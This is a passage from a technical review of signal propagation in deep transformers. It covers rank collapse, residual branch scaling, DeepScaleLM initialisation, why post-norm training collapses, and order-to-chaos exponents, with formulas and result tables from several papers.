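With α = 1, the contribution of the mean token doubles in every block. For 128 perpendicular tokens, m_0 is only 1/128, but ρ reaches 0.5 after 7 blocks and 0.97 after 12. After 24 blocks, 1 − ρ is 8 × 10⁻⁶. Residual connections thus prevent exact collapse at any finite depth, as Dong and colleagues argued, but in this model the tokens are close to collapse after 12 blocks.

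With α = 1/√L, the growth factor is (1 + 1/L)^L, which stays below e ≈ 2.718 at any depth. Perpendicular tokens end with ρ of at most 0.013, and tokens that start at ρ = 0.5 end at no more than 0.73. Any scale that shrinks faster with depth would also keep ρ below 1, and the choice between 1/√L and 1/L depends on how fast the network learns.

This result assumes a linear MLP. ReLU raises similarity, so the linear network gives a lower bound on ρ. The bound implies that unscaled ReLU networks collapse too, and faster, but not that ρ stays below 1 in scaled ones. The pre-norm recursion of the previous section includes ReLU and gives partial evidence that it does, since ρ was 0.03 after twelve blocks with GPT-2's factor of 1/√(2L). Noci and colleagues also measured similarity in networks up to 200 layers deep. With the 1/√L factor, similarity differed little between pre-norm, post-norm and unnormalised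 networks. Without the factor, it rose more slowly in pre-norm networks, where the growing residual stream reduces the relative effect of each branch.

Dropout also prevents full collapse, according to *Transformers Get Stable* (2024). The similarity between tokens quickly settles below 1, even without a smaller branch scale. Dropout zeroes different random coordinates in different tokens, so even identical tokens become slightly different.

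### An explanation for adaptive optimisers

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate to all weights, and transformers usually train poorly with it. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. Noci and colleagues proposed that transformers need this scaling partly because query and key gradients are much smaller than value gradients. In a five-layer post-norm network that learned to reverse sequences of digits, Adam gave the queries a larger effective learning rate than the values. The gap widened with depth and changed little during training.

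If this is right, correcting the imbalance by hand should make SGD competitive. Noci and colleagues removed all normalisation layers, set α to 1/√L at the start and let training adjust it. They also multiplied the attention scores by a constant τ, which scales the query and key gradients by the same factor. They chose τ = 8.5 to match the expected gradient sizes and phased it in over the first 1,000 steps. They tested this on German-to-English translation, using a model with six encoder and six decoder layers, a width of 512 and four heads. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, and averaged each score over five runs. ReZero, which starts every branch at zero, and T-Fixup are earlier methods for training without normalisation.

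| Network | Optimiser | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | SGD | 31.36 |
| No normalisation, 1/√L branches | SGD | 32.79 |
| No normalisation, 1/√L branches, τ = 8.5 | SGD | 35.69 |
| Post-norm | Adam | 35.39 |
| Pre-norm | Adam | 35.10 |
| ReZero | Adam | 34.55 |
| T-Fixup | Adam | 35.59 |

The branch scale alone gained 1.4 points over post-norm SGD, and τ added another 2.9. That supports the explanation, but the SGD runs lasted 250,000 updates and the Adam runs 100,000, so the comparison with Adam is not equal. Multiplying the scores by 8.5 also makes attention less uniform, so τ changes what the layer computes as well as its gradients. Noci and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and said other factors may contribute to Adam's advantage.

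### The attention matrix as an average plus noise

Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, objected that Noci and colleagues had assumed part of what they set out to explain, since a uniform attention matrix already has rank one. They kept the weights random instead. If the input tokens are perpendicular and of unit length, the numbers exp(a_st) are independent, so A is a table of independent positive numbers with each row divided by its sum. It splits into

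A = (1/n) 11ᵀ + B,

where 11ᵀ is the n × n matrix of ones. The first part has rank one and a singular value of 1. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions.) The rows of B sum to zero, and its singular values form a bulk that extends up to about 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of exp(a_st) relative to its mean. For Gaussian scores σ² = e^v − 1. At v = 1 and n = 1,000 the largest singular value in the bulk is about 0.08.

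The rank-one part gives every position the same average of all tokens at full strength. B gives each position its own random mixture of tokens, so all the differences between outputs come from B. Each further attention layer preserves the average and shrinks the differences by another factor of order 1/√n, so longer sequences collapse in fewer layers.

To measure collapse, Nait Saada and colleagues used the *stable rank*, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. It is roughly the number of significant directions in the matrix. They proved that after one attention layer, the stable rank of the n × n matrix of token overlaps tends to 1 as the sequence grows. They called this rank collapse in width, where width means sequence length rather than d, and described it as tokens converging to a single point.

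Tokens can still differ substantially after one attention layer, even when the stable rank is close to 1. Tokens that start perpendicular have a cosine similarity of e^(−v) after one layer, regardless of n. At v = 1 and n = 1,000, the similarity is 0.37, while the stable rank is about 1.01. The stable rank is this low because the average lies in one direction, while the differences from it are spread over the other 999. Most of each token's squared length still comes from its difference from the average. The tokens become nearly identical only after further layers.

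The proposed remedy is to subtract 1/n from every attention weight, which leaves only B. Nait Saada and colleagues proved that the stable rank then grows in proportion to n. Their experiments showed the same growth in networks with residual connections, layer normalisation or both, whereas without the subtraction the stable rank fell towards 1 in all of them. The remedy slowed collapse with depth but did not stop it. Collapse persisted even when they replaced the attention matrix with the identity, because products of random value matrices also favour a few directions.

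They also proved that the squared gradients for the value weights grow at least as fast as n^(L−1) in the unmodified network, but only linearly with d after the subtraction. The n^(L−1) growth depends on their drawing the value weights with variance 1 to compensate for the shrinkage by B. The usual variance of 1/d would remove it.

At ordinary scales, the subtraction can leave attention with almost no output. With v = 0.094 and n = 196, the output of B for perpendicular tokens has variance about 5 × 10⁻⁵, while the residual stream has q = 1. Nait Saada and colleagues acknowledged the extreme case, in which attention is exactly uniform and nothing remains after the subtraction.

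The theory assumes perpendicular tokens, which real text does not have, but the predicted gap between the largest singular value and the bulk still appeared in untrained RoBERTa and TinyBERT encoders. In TinyBERT, whose width is 312, the gap was present even when the sequence was longer than the width. The theory fit deeper layers less well, where more large eigenvalues appeared and the attention matrix approached uniformity, as it must when tokens become alike. Removing all the outliers at every layer took much more computation and worked hardly better than removing only the largest.

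### What happens once training begins

The calculations by Noci and colleagues and by Nait Saada and colleagues describe transformers only at initialisation. They average over independent random weights, but the first updates make the query, key and value weights depend on one another and on the data. After that, scores no longer have mean zero, attention need not be uniform, and the formulas for ρ and the gradients need not apply. Trained transformers evidently do distinguish their tokens. Nait Saada and colleagues placed training outside their scope. They noted that earlier work had subtracted exactly 1/n from the attention weights and seen better image segmentation, but their theory does not predict such gains.

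Dong and colleagues' bound holds for any weights with sufficiently small norms, trained or not. Trained BERT, Albert and XLNet models also collapsed without residual connections, but not with them.

For a complete transformer, then, the prediction is about whether learning starts. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) likewise treats avoiding collapse at initialisation as a prerequisite for learning useful features, while the learning itself depends on training dynamics. There is little evidence that a badly collapsed network can recover. In Noci and colleagues' best translation model, the similarity between tokens did not increase significantly during training, even though the branch scales grew, but that model started with the 1/√L factor and so had no collapse to recover from.

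Collapse can also occur in the middle of training. *Force without transmission* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately drove pre-norm language models, 12 or 24 layers deep and 128 wide, to a rank below 1.5 in the last block. The experiments produced ten such collapses across the two depths and five random seeds, and were then repeated with new seeds. Adding a loss term that rewards higher rank did not reverse the collapse.

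## DeepScaleLM and the placement of layer normalisation

Calculations that leave out dropout or treat the MLP as linear can give wrong estimates of how similar the tokens of a deep network become and how large its gradients are. *Transformers Get Stable*, by Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, accounts for both dropout and the MLP's nonlinearity. It derives the mean and variance of the activations, the variance of the gradients and the correlation between tokens for every component of a transformer, then combines the results into predictions for whole networks. Kedia and colleagues used these predictions to design DeepScaleLM, an initialisation for networks hundreds of blocks deep. The same formulas help to explain why post-norm transformers are harder to train than pre-norm ones.

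### Formulas for single components

Dropout has the simplest formula. During training it sets each coordinate to zero with probability δ and divides the survivors by 1 − δ, which leaves the expected value of a coordinate x unchanged. Its expected square becomes (1 − δ) · x²/(1 − δ)², or x²/(1 − δ). Two tokens lose different coordinates at random, so their expected overlap stays the same. Hence

q → q/(1 − δ),  p → p,  ρ → (1 − δ)ρ.

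For Gaussian inputs of variance σ², ReLU produces outputs with mean σ/√(2π) and variance σ²(π − 1)/(2π). The squared mean and the variance add up to σ²/2. Kedia and colleagues keep track of the mean separately because the next weight matrix turns it into variance, and tracking only the variance would leave out 32 per cent of the signal. After that matrix and dropout at rate δ, the MLP's output has similarity (1 − δ) f(ρ), where ρ is the input similarity and f is the arc-cosine function from the (q, p) recursion. At δ = 0.1, the MLP makes tokens more alike when ρ is below 0.64 and less alike when it is above.

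Attention needed more care. If one treats the attention weights as independent of the values, the predictions disagree strongly with simulations, because the keys and the values come from the same token vectors. Kedia and colleagues therefore split each normalised token into a part common to the whole sequence, with variance ρ, and an individual part, with variance 1 − ρ. The attention weights sum to one, so the common part passes through intact. The individual parts mostly cancel, though not entirely, since the softmax favours tokens whose individual parts happen to line up with the query. The law of large numbers over tokens fixes the denominator of the softmax, and the central limit theorem gives the spread of the numerator. Without dropout, and before the value and output matrices act, the variance comes to approximately

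ρ + (1 − ρ)² v/d + (1 − ρ) e^(v(1−ρ))/n,

where v is the variance of the attention scores. The first and last terms agree with the earlier calculation for general attention weights. The middle one is new and comes from the link between keys and values. With v = 1, ρ = 0.5, d = 256 and n = 512, the second and third terms are 0.001 and 0.002, against 0.5 for the first. Dropping both gives the attention block an output variance of c_att ρ/(1 − δ) and an output similarity of 1 − δ. The derivation requires n and d to be large compared with the scale of the scores, and the simulations of the softmax went no further than a score variance of 1.

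In the backward pass, layer normalisation divides the squared gradient by the q of its input, so an input with q = 4 reduces the squared gradient to a quarter. This explains much of the difference between pre-norm and post-norm.

Starting the recursion also requires the similarity of the inputs. For text, Kedia and colleagues assume that word frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on). A vocabulary of 30,000 words then gives ρ = 0.23. Repeated words contribute only 0.005 of this. The rest is a constant 2/9, which would be expected if a third of the input variance comes from a marker shared by all tokens in a text segment, as in BERT. They measured 0.46 for ImageNet photographs and 0.29 for speech, so real inputs start well away from the perpendicular tokens that many calculations assume.

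### Whole networks: linear growth in one design, exponential decay in the other

In a pre-norm block, dropout enlarges both terms that the recursion adds to q:

q → q + (c_att ρ + c_mlp)/(1 − δ).

Once the similarity has settled, q grows by the same amount in every block. The paper's worked example uses Glorot and Bengio's Xavier initialisation, with weight variance 2/(inputs + outputs). The value matrix of one head has d inputs and d/H outputs, so its variance is close to 2/d, which makes c_att about 2, while c_mlp is 0.32. With 10 per cent dropout, each block adds a little over 2, and a network of 192 blocks ends with q above 400. Late blocks have a weak effect on such a stream, which Kedia and colleagues connect with the finding that Llama-2-70B loses little accuracy on question answering when up to almost half of its layers are removed from the deep end.

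With dropout, the similarity ρ settles below 1, at an average of what the two branches produce, weighted by their variances. At the Xavier values this is about 0.88. Without dropout (δ = 0), the same equation has the solution ρ = 1 for any weights. Noci and colleagues found near-identical tokens after about a dozen layers. Kedia and colleagues repeated that setting without dropout and attributed the result to a non-standard version of Xavier, which makes the value weights much larger and lets attention outweigh the MLP. This explains the speed of the collapse, but by their own equation a network without dropout drifts towards ρ = 1 at any initialisation, only more slowly, and many large language models now train without dropout.

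In a pre-norm network, normalisation divides only the branch gradients by q, so the squared gradient follows the power law described earlier. At block b, it is about L/b times its value at the last block.

Post-norm behaves differently because the normalisation also covers the skip path. Write a for c_att/(1 − δ). The attention output raises q from 1 to 1 + aρ, and normalisation brings it back to 1. Going backwards, the normalisation therefore divides the squared gradient by 1 + aρ. The gradient then takes two routes: the skip path carries it unchanged, and the attention branch multiplies it by aρ_g, where ρ_g is the cosine similarity between the gradients of different tokens. The whole step multiplies the squared gradient by

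(1 + aρ_g)/(1 + aρ).

The MLP has no effect because its corresponding numerator and denominator are equal. Any difference between ρ_g and ρ recurs in every block, so the gradient shrinks or grows exponentially. Solving the paper's equations at the Xavier values gives ρ = 0.888 and ρ_g = 0.867. The resulting factor of 0.984 leaves 5 per cent of the squared gradient after 192 blocks, whereas a factor of 0.96 would leave 0.03 per cent after 200. The direction and rate of the change depend on the second decimal place of the two similarities, which makes this prediction far more sensitive to small changes than the prediction that q grows linearly.

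### What DeepScaleLM rescales

DeepScaleLM scales each residual branch so that its output has variance one, then adds that output to the residual stream in proportions that keep the stream's variance at one.

- The embeddings have variance (1 − δ)/k, where k is the number of embedding types that the model adds together. After dropout, their sum has q = 1.
- Both MLP matrices have variance √((1 − δ)/2)/d, which cancels the 1/(1 − δ) from dropout and the factors from ReLU and from the MLP's fourfold width.
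- For attention, the output variance depends on ρ, so the scheme calculates ρ block by block and chooses the value and output weights of each block to make c_att ρ/(1 − δ) equal to one.
- Each addition becomes λx + αF(x), with λ² + α² = 1 and α² = 2/L.

If x and F(x) both have q = 1 and are uncorrelated, their weighted sum has q = λ² + α² = 1 at any depth. In the backward pass, each pre-norm block similarly multiplies the squared gradient by 1 + O(1/L), so the product over L blocks stays bounded. The similarity stays below 1 − 1/e², about 0.86. GPT-2 also scales down its branches with depth, but it does not scale down the skip path, and its scaling does not correct for the dependence of the attention output on ρ.

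Unit variance at initialisation is compatible with any α, including α² = 0.5, but the choice strongly affects training. In a 96-block network with this initialisation, α² = 0.5 made training diverge, whereas α² = 2/L gave the best result in the comparison. Both networks start with the same q in every block, but training makes a branch's output correlate with the stream it joins. The cross term, which averaged zero at initialisation, then becomes positive, so q grows and normalisation shrinks the gradients. A small α limits both effects. The output variance could still rise well above one in the deepest networks, though Kedia and colleagues never saw it exceed 30. For post-norm models, their theory requires α² of order 1/L² to bound the gradient under such correlations, but they kept 1/L, arguing that weaker branches learn more slowly.

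Most DeepScaleLM training runs used a simpler variant that gives the attention weights the same variance as the MLP weights. The attention output then has variance ρ/2, and the variance of the pre-norm stream ends between 0.51 and 0.75. In a 192-block pre-norm model, the simpler variant reached a perplexity of 17.9 (the exponential of the test loss, so lower is better), against 17.0 for the full scheme and 38.2 for Xavier weights with the same α and λ. Variance need not be exactly one, as long as it doesn't drift with depth.

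### How well the formulas fit

Kedia and colleagues simulated each component over a wide range of sizes, correlations and dropout rates. The error stayed below 10 per cent in 99 per cent of cases for every quantity except the gradient variance of attention, which had a median error of 2.2 per cent but errors above 44 per cent in the worst 1 per cent of cases. For whole networks on real text, the predicted variances had a median relative error of 5.2 per cent and a mean of 6.8 per cent. The predictions were accurate to within 10 per cent at depths from 1 to 768 and widths from 128 to 6,096.

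They also compared the predictions with trained models. In a pre-norm model with 30 billion parameters and 64 blocks, the gradients still followed the predicted curve after 150,000 steps, and in a 48-block model the squared norm still grew linearly after 100,000 steps. This agreement is better than one would expect from a theory that assumes independent random weights. But a roughly linear q and a hyperbolic gradient follow from the pre-norm design as long as each block adds a similar amount, so the match is weak evidence that the details of the formulas still hold after training.

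The paper predicts that the gradient through the softmax depends exponentially on the variance of the attention scores. Setting the query and key weights to twice their Xavier values made the gradients in a 192-block network explode 10,000-fold. In the paper's tests, the method of Noci and colleagues diverged at both 96 and 192 blocks, which the paper attributes to the method enlarging the scores.

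### Deeper and narrower models

The main training experiment tested whether deeper, narrower models perform better at a fixed parameter count. The models were post-norm BERT encoders, which learn to fill in masked words, and each was trained on 6.6 billion tokens. Quadrupling the number of blocks while halving the width keeps both parameters and computation about the same.

| Blocks × width | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, DeepScaleLM |
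|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1,024 | 185 | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| 48 × 512 | 168 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| 192 × 256 | 160 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| 768 × 128 | 156 | diverged | 18.4 |
| 24 × 1,024 | 336 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| 96 × 512 | 319 | diverged | 11.7 |
| 384 × 256 | 311 | diverged | 12.3 |

DeepScaleLM made the 768-block network trainable, but that network did worse than an ordinary 12-block one. The deepest model in the results tables has 768 blocks, although the abstract refers to 1,000 layers. DeepScaleLM was useful between 48 and 384 blocks, where the gains were large. Its 192-block model slightly outperformed the standard 24-block model, which has twice the parameters. At 12 and 24 blocks, DeepScaleLM did worse than the standard initialisation.

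The advantage shrank in other settings. For GPT-style models, which predict the next token, moving from 12 blocks to 48 lowered the pre-norm perplexity from 11.6 to 11.2, with 13 per cent fewer parameters. In the post-norm version, DeepScaleLM cut the perplexity of the 12-block model from 12.7 to 11.5, but extra depth then raised it to 11.7. An image classifier four times as deep as its baseline reached 80.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after 300 epochs, against 79.8 per cent for the baseline. Speech translation from English improved by 0.7 to 2.6 BLEU points. In the longest run, on 64 billion tokens, a 48-block BERT beat the usual 12-block one on perplexity (7.8 against 8.3) and on reading comprehension, by two to three percentage points.

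The largest models they trained with the method have 329 million parameters at 96 blocks and 355 million at 24, far fewer than the 30 billion in the model on which they only measured gradients. They repeated the pre-training runs only for the 12-block models, where the standard error was about 0.1, and trained the others once. The BERT gains are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the GPT gains of 0.1 to 0.4 are harder to judge.

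### Warm-up and the case for pre-norm

The theory behind DeepScaleLM appeared in 2024, after most of the field had chosen pre-norm. The original transformer, which is post-norm, needs *warm-up*, a period in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its maximum. Xiong, Yang and colleagues measured the effect of warm-up in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. Their post-norm model translated German into English with a BLEU score of about 34 with 4,000 steps of warm-up and 8.45 with none. With 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at one maximum learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate.

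Their explanation is that gradients are large near the output, and it depends on the division of gradients by q. In a post-norm network, the input to the last normalisation has q = 1.5 at any depth. In a pre-norm network, the stream's q grows by between 0.5 and 1.5 per block before the final normalisation, so the gradient of the last MLP shrinks as 1/√L. The measured norm of that gradient stayed at about 1.6 in post-norm models with 6 to 14 layers in both the encoder and decoder, and fell with depth in pre-norm models. As predicted, pre-norm models trained without warm-up. They reached a similar BLEU score, matching at the ninth checkpoint what the post-norm model achieved at the fifteenth.

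The experiment is more persuasive than the explanation. The theorem gives upper bounds, which cannot by themselves show that post-norm gradients are large. A large gradient alone also should not produce a large step in Adam, which rescales its steps, yet Adam needed the warm-up too. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) pointed instead to how far an update shifts the output of a post-norm network. Its 18-layer post-norm model failed even when the warm-up was extended from 8,000 steps to 32,000. For smaller networks, *GradInit* (2021), a method that learns the scale of the initial weights, trained the original post-norm design without warm-up.

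Interest in post-norm persisted because it sometimes gives better models. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* compared post-norm with pre-norm on a translation task, using 15 combinations of learning rate and optimiser setting. Post-norm diverged in seven of them and pre-norm in none, but post-norm beat pre-norm in seven of the eight where both converged. In the GPT baselines of Kedia and colleagues, pre-norm was better by about 1.1 points of perplexity at both sizes.

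### How post-norm training collapses

What goes wrong inside a deep post-norm language model during training was still unclear when Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, traced it in two stages. The first stage takes place at initialisation and concerns token similarity. In their decoder, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, near-uniform attention gives every token the average of the text so far. For a long sequence, their formula for one post-norm attention layer reduces to the uniform-attention result,

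ρ → ρ(1 + c_att)/(1 + c_att ρ).

The ratio ρ/(1 − ρ) therefore grows by a factor of 1 + c_att in each block. Their initialisation has c_att = 1/9, so 48 blocks multiply the ratio by 157, raising the similarity between tokens from 0.1 to 0.95. In pre-norm networks the similarity again rises more slowly.

Their MLP is a SwiGLU layer, which slightly reduces similarity, unlike a ReLU MLP. It multiplies one linear projection of the token by a second that has passed through a smooth variant of ReLU. The first projection alone preserves similarity, and the multiplication lowers it. The reduction is at most about 0.011 per block, too little to offset the increase from attention. On a 48-block network, the predicted curves had the same sign and scale as the measurements but visibly differed from them. Subtracting the prefix average from the attention matrix removed most of the growth in similarity.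 This is stronger evidence that averaging causes the growth than the predicted curves are.

The second stage explains why training fails to undo the damage. Let g be the factor by which a residual step (skip path plus branch) enlarges the gradient norm, and let q be the squared norm of the stream just before normalisation. When all tokens are identical, the step and the normalisation together change the gradient norm by a factor of at most g/√q. At initialisation, the square of this ratio is the post-norm factor that Kedia and colleagues derived, with g² = 1 + aρ_g and q = 1 + aρ, which nearly cancel. Once tokens are identical, training updates to the branches' output weights increase q, and if g doesn't grow as much as √q, the gradient shrinks at every block during backpropagation. In a pre-norm network, the division by √q applies only to the branch, so the skip path still carries the gradient.

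Wang and colleagues tested this on a Llama 2-style decoder with 48 blocks, a width of 512 and about 180 million parameters, trained on web text with 2,000 warm-up steps. At a maximum learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴, it trained stably for all 40,000 steps. At 8 × 10⁻⁴, the loss and the similarity in the last layer both jumped at around step 2,644. The factor g rose but stayed below 2.5, while 1/√q dropped sharply, and g/√q fell below one in most of the layers they measured, with the exception of the first attention layer. Within ten steps, the gradients of the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, while those of the late layers changed much less.

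After the jump, the loss stayed near the entropy of the overall token frequencies. This is the lowest loss possible when every position holds the same vector, because the model must then make the same prediction everywhere, and the best such prediction is the overall frequency of each token. At that point, the weights in the collapsed layers also stop receiving gradients. Each weight's gradient is the shared input vector multiplied by the sum of the errors at all positions, and the errors add up to zero when the predictions match the frequencies. Three further runs at learning rates from 1.2 to 1.8 × 10⁻³ collapsed at different times, and all stayed near this loss.

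These runs test the post-norm part of the theory in a different kind of model, and the shrinking gradients fit it. They used a standard initialisation, so they do not show whether DeepScaleLM would have prevented the collapse. The models have 180 million parameters, which makes them no larger than the BERT models of 2024. The learning-rate threshold also limits what any calculation at initialisation can predict. A learning rate one third higher made the difference between the network that collapsed and the one that trained for 40,000 steps, although both began with the same weight variances and the same expected similarity between tokens. Wang and colleagues could not explain why the jump happens at a particular step.

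## Two exponents at initialisation and the test loss after training

Even with the optimiser and learning rate fixed, the initialisation may decide how well training goes. In *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (2024), Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues claim that two exponents calculated before training predict the test loss after it. One describes the angles between tokens and the other describes the gradients. Their calculation keeps the MLP nonlinear, so it can describe a network in which the MLP pushes tokens apart as fast as attention pulls them together.

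### Tokens as particles

The paper treats the n token vectors as particles moving through d-dimensional space, with each block as one time step. As in the (q, p) recursion, all particles start with the same squared norm and the same pairwise overlap, so they start at the corners of a regular simplex (an equilateral triangle generalised to more points).

The network is a pre-norm transformer with one attention head, no output matrix and a value matrix of variance 1/d. The MLP has tanh activations, no biases and weights of variance σ_w²/d. Each attention or MLP layer F updates the stream as

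x → √(1 − α²) x + α F(LN(x)).

DeepScaleLM also uses squared scales that sum to one, but its α depends on the depth, whereas here α is a free parameter. The smaller skip scale lets q settle at a fixed value, which is necessary for the analysis below.

### The annealed approximation

For normalised tokens, the overlap between the attention outputs of tokens s and s′ is the sum of A_st A_s′u ρ_tu over all t and u, where ρ_tu is the cosine similarity of tokens t and u. The calculation therefore needs the expected value of a product of two attention weights. Each weight is a ratio of random numbers, and the expected value of such a ratio has no simple formula. The *annealed approximation* replaces the expected ratio by the ratio of the expected values:

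E[A_st A_s′u] ≈ E[exp(a_st + a_s′u)] / Σ_r Σ_w E[exp(a_sr + a_s′w)].

These expectations are easy. At large d the scores are Gaussian with mean zero and variance v, and the covariance of a_st and a_s′u is v ρ_ss′ ρ_tu. The exponential of a mean-zero Gaussian variable has expected value e to the power of half its variance, so the numerator is e^v exp(v ρ_ss′ ρ_tu). The factor e^v cancels. For a single token (s = s′), the n pairs with t = u each have weight e^v and the other n(n − 1) pairs have weight e^(vρ). Adding up the pairs gives the squared norm and overlap of the attention output:

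q_att = ρ + (1 − ρ) / [1 + (n − 1) e^(−v(1−ρ))],

p_att = ρ + (1 − ρ) / [1 + (n − 1) e^(−vρ(1−ρ))].

When v is small, both exponentials are close to 1, and q_att and p_att are both ρ plus a term of order 1/n. This is the uniform-attention result, and the output is close to rank one. When v is large and the tokens are perpendicular, q_att approaches 1 while p_att stays at 1/n. Each token then copies one other token, and the copies mostly differ. With 256 perpendicular tokens, q_att is 0.011 at v = 1, 0.49 at v = 5.5 and 0.99 at v = 10.

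Cowsik and colleagues state that the approximation requires many tokens and a softmax that no single term dominates. Their second limit violates this condition, because each token copies one other token and so one term dominates its softmax. The formula still gives the correct value at that limit, because two tokens that each pick a token at random pick the same one with probability 1/n. The formula is least reliable between the limits, around v = ln n, and this is a serious problem for long sequences.

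The approximation becomes exact as ρ approaches 1, because nearly identical tokens have nearly equal scores. Both exponents are calculated near ρ = 1, so errors at large v do not affect them. But the exponents also do not depend on v.

### Attention pulls tokens together and the MLP pushes them apart

As in the earlier analyses, attention makes similar tokens more similar, because its two formulas differ only by a term of order (1 − ρ)³ and the skip connection multiplies the existing difference q − p by 1 − α².

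A tanh MLP with large weights has the opposite effect. Large weights push most hidden units close to −1 or +1, so a unit acts almost like a switch. Two similar tokens that fall on opposite sides of a unit's threshold get opposite outputs. Two numbers describe the MLP near collapse: its output variance G, and the factor χ by which it multiplies a small squared distance between two normalised tokens. The paper's formula for χ is the χ₁ of fully connected networks applied to two layers in a row,

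χ = σ_w⁴ E[φ′(σ_w z)²] E[φ′(σ_w √g z)²],  g = E[φ(σ_w z)²],

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. If the last weight matrix has variance 1/d, as this formula implies, χ rises from 0.30 at σ_w = 1 to 1.29 at σ_w = 2 and 2.84 at σ_w = 3, while G rises only from 0.24 to 0.56 and 0.71.

Iterating the whole block brings q and p to a fixed point, where they stop changing. Identical tokens stay identical, so there is always a fixed point where all tokens are the same. With α = 1/√8, this fixed point is stable for σ_w below about 2, and the tokens collapse onto a single direction in what is called the ordered phase. In the chaotic phase, at larger σ_w, the collapsed state is unstable, and the tokens settle at some similarity below 1, forming a regular simplex. In both phases, q and p begin to settle after about five blocks.

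Cowsik and colleagues argue that the chaotic phase does not cure rank collapse, because a network that exponentially magnifies small differences between tokens also scrambles the information in them.

### The angle exponent

A *Lyapunov exponent* is the average exponential rate at which a small disturbance grows or shrinks over many steps of a system. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) defines it for neural networks using the length of the disturbance, which changes by a factor of e^(λL) over L layers. The angle exponent λ_a is the corresponding rate for 1 − ρ, which is proportional to the squared distance between two normalised tokens, so λ_a is twice an exponent defined using the length.

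The calculation near collapse takes two steps. Attention changes q − p by a factor 1 − α². The MLP step then keeps a fraction 1 − α² of what is left and adds α²χ/q₂ times it, where q₂ is the squared norm of the stream as it enters the MLP. One block therefore multiplies q − p by

R_a = (1 − α²) (1 − α² + α² χ/q₂),

and λ_a = ln R_a. Tokens collapse when λ_a is negative and separate when it is positive. If the attention and MLP branches have the same small α, q settles at (1 + G)/2 and the boundary λ_a = 0 lies at

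χ = 1 + G.

The right-hand side is the squared norm that the two branches add, relative to α². Attention adds 1 and the MLP adds G. The MLP must increase the distances between tokens enough to match both contributions. If attention becomes stronger, the MLP needs larger weights or a larger branch scale to keep the network on the boundary.

This balance depends on the activation function. Cowsik and colleagues chose tanh as a generic nonlinearity and expected the choice to matter little. For ReLU, however, the arc-cosine formula has slope 1 at ρ = 1, so χ equals G and can never reach 1 + G. A ReLU network of this design is therefore in the ordered phase for any weight scale. Larger weights can cancel attention's pull and produce the chaotic phase only if the activation function separates similar inputs.

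On the boundary, R_a equals 1, so the next term in the expansion determines how the difference between tokens, ε = 1 − ρ, shrinks. Each block changes ε to ε − cε² for some positive constant c. The reciprocal 1/ε then grows by about c per block, so ε shrinks as 1/(cL), and doubling the depth halves it. In the ordered phase, the decay is exponential. At α = 1/√8 and σ_w = 2, for example, R_a is 0.943, which leaves 39 per cent of a small difference after 16 blocks and 0.3 per cent after 100.

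Both exponents are also close to zero when α is small, regardless of the weights. The change per block is proportional to α², so if α² is proportional to 1/L, the total change over the network stays bounded at any depth. The paper suggests that this is why 1/√L scaling works well, and it agrees with the result that Noci and colleagues derived for a linear MLP.

### The gradient exponent

The gradient exponent λ_g describes how the squared size of the output's derivatives with respect to the input changes per block. In fully connected networks, the same factor χ₁ governs both the forward and backward directions, so activations and gradients share one boundary. In a transformer, attention prevents a single factor from governing both.

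Consider two kinds of small change to the tokens of a nearly collapsed network. If different tokens change in different ways that cancel on average, uniform attention averages the changes away, so they pass only through the skip connection and the MLP. Their factor per block is R_a. If all tokens change by the same vector, the average changes too, and attention passes it on. The factor is then

R_g = (1 − α² + α²/q₁) (1 − α² + α² χ/q₂),

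where q₁ is the squared norm of the stream as it enters the attention layer. The extra term α²/q₁ is absent from R_a, and it moves the line λ_g = 0 to smaller weights than the line λ_a = 0. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that transformers have four phases, since tokens can collapse or separate while gradients vanish or explode.

Their formulas actually rule out one of the four near the collapsed state. A network of n tokens has n − 1 independent kinds of difference and one kind of shared change. Multiplying out the paper's matrix algebra gives the squared derivative after L blocks, relative to its starting value:

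(1 − 1/n) R_a^L + (1/n) R_g^L.

R_g is always larger than R_a, so near ρ = 1, gradients explode whenever tokens separate. In the chaotic phase, tokens soon move away from ρ = 1, and the formula no longer strictly applies.

The formula also makes the sign of λ_g depend on depth. With the settled values of q, R_g simplifies to 1 + α²(χ − G)/q₁. For a tanh MLP without biases, χ is always larger than G, so R_g is above 1 and the shared change always grows. But it starts with a weight of only 1/n, so the shrinking differences can outweigh it in a shallow network. The following values are for α = 1/√8 and n = 256.

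| σ_w | R_a (differences between tokens) | R_g (change shared by all tokens) | Squared gradient after 16 blocks | Squared gradient after 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.816 | 1.012 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.943 | 1.119 | 0.41 | 290 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.315 | 6.9 | 3 × 10⁹ |

At σ_w = 2, gradients shrink over 16 blocks, return to their original size at about 49 blocks and then explode. A line λ_g = 0 measured in a 16-block network is therefore specific to that depth and sequence length. The review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) argues more generally that deep networks have a small, fixed number of layers, so only finite-step exponents make sense for them.

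### Checks on random networks

Cowsik and colleagues measured λ_a by drawing random tokens with a similarity of 0.99, passing them through one random block and comparing 1 − ρ before and after. The measurements agreed closely with the theory across a range of α and σ_w, and when they varied the attention and MLP branch scales separately at σ_w = 2.

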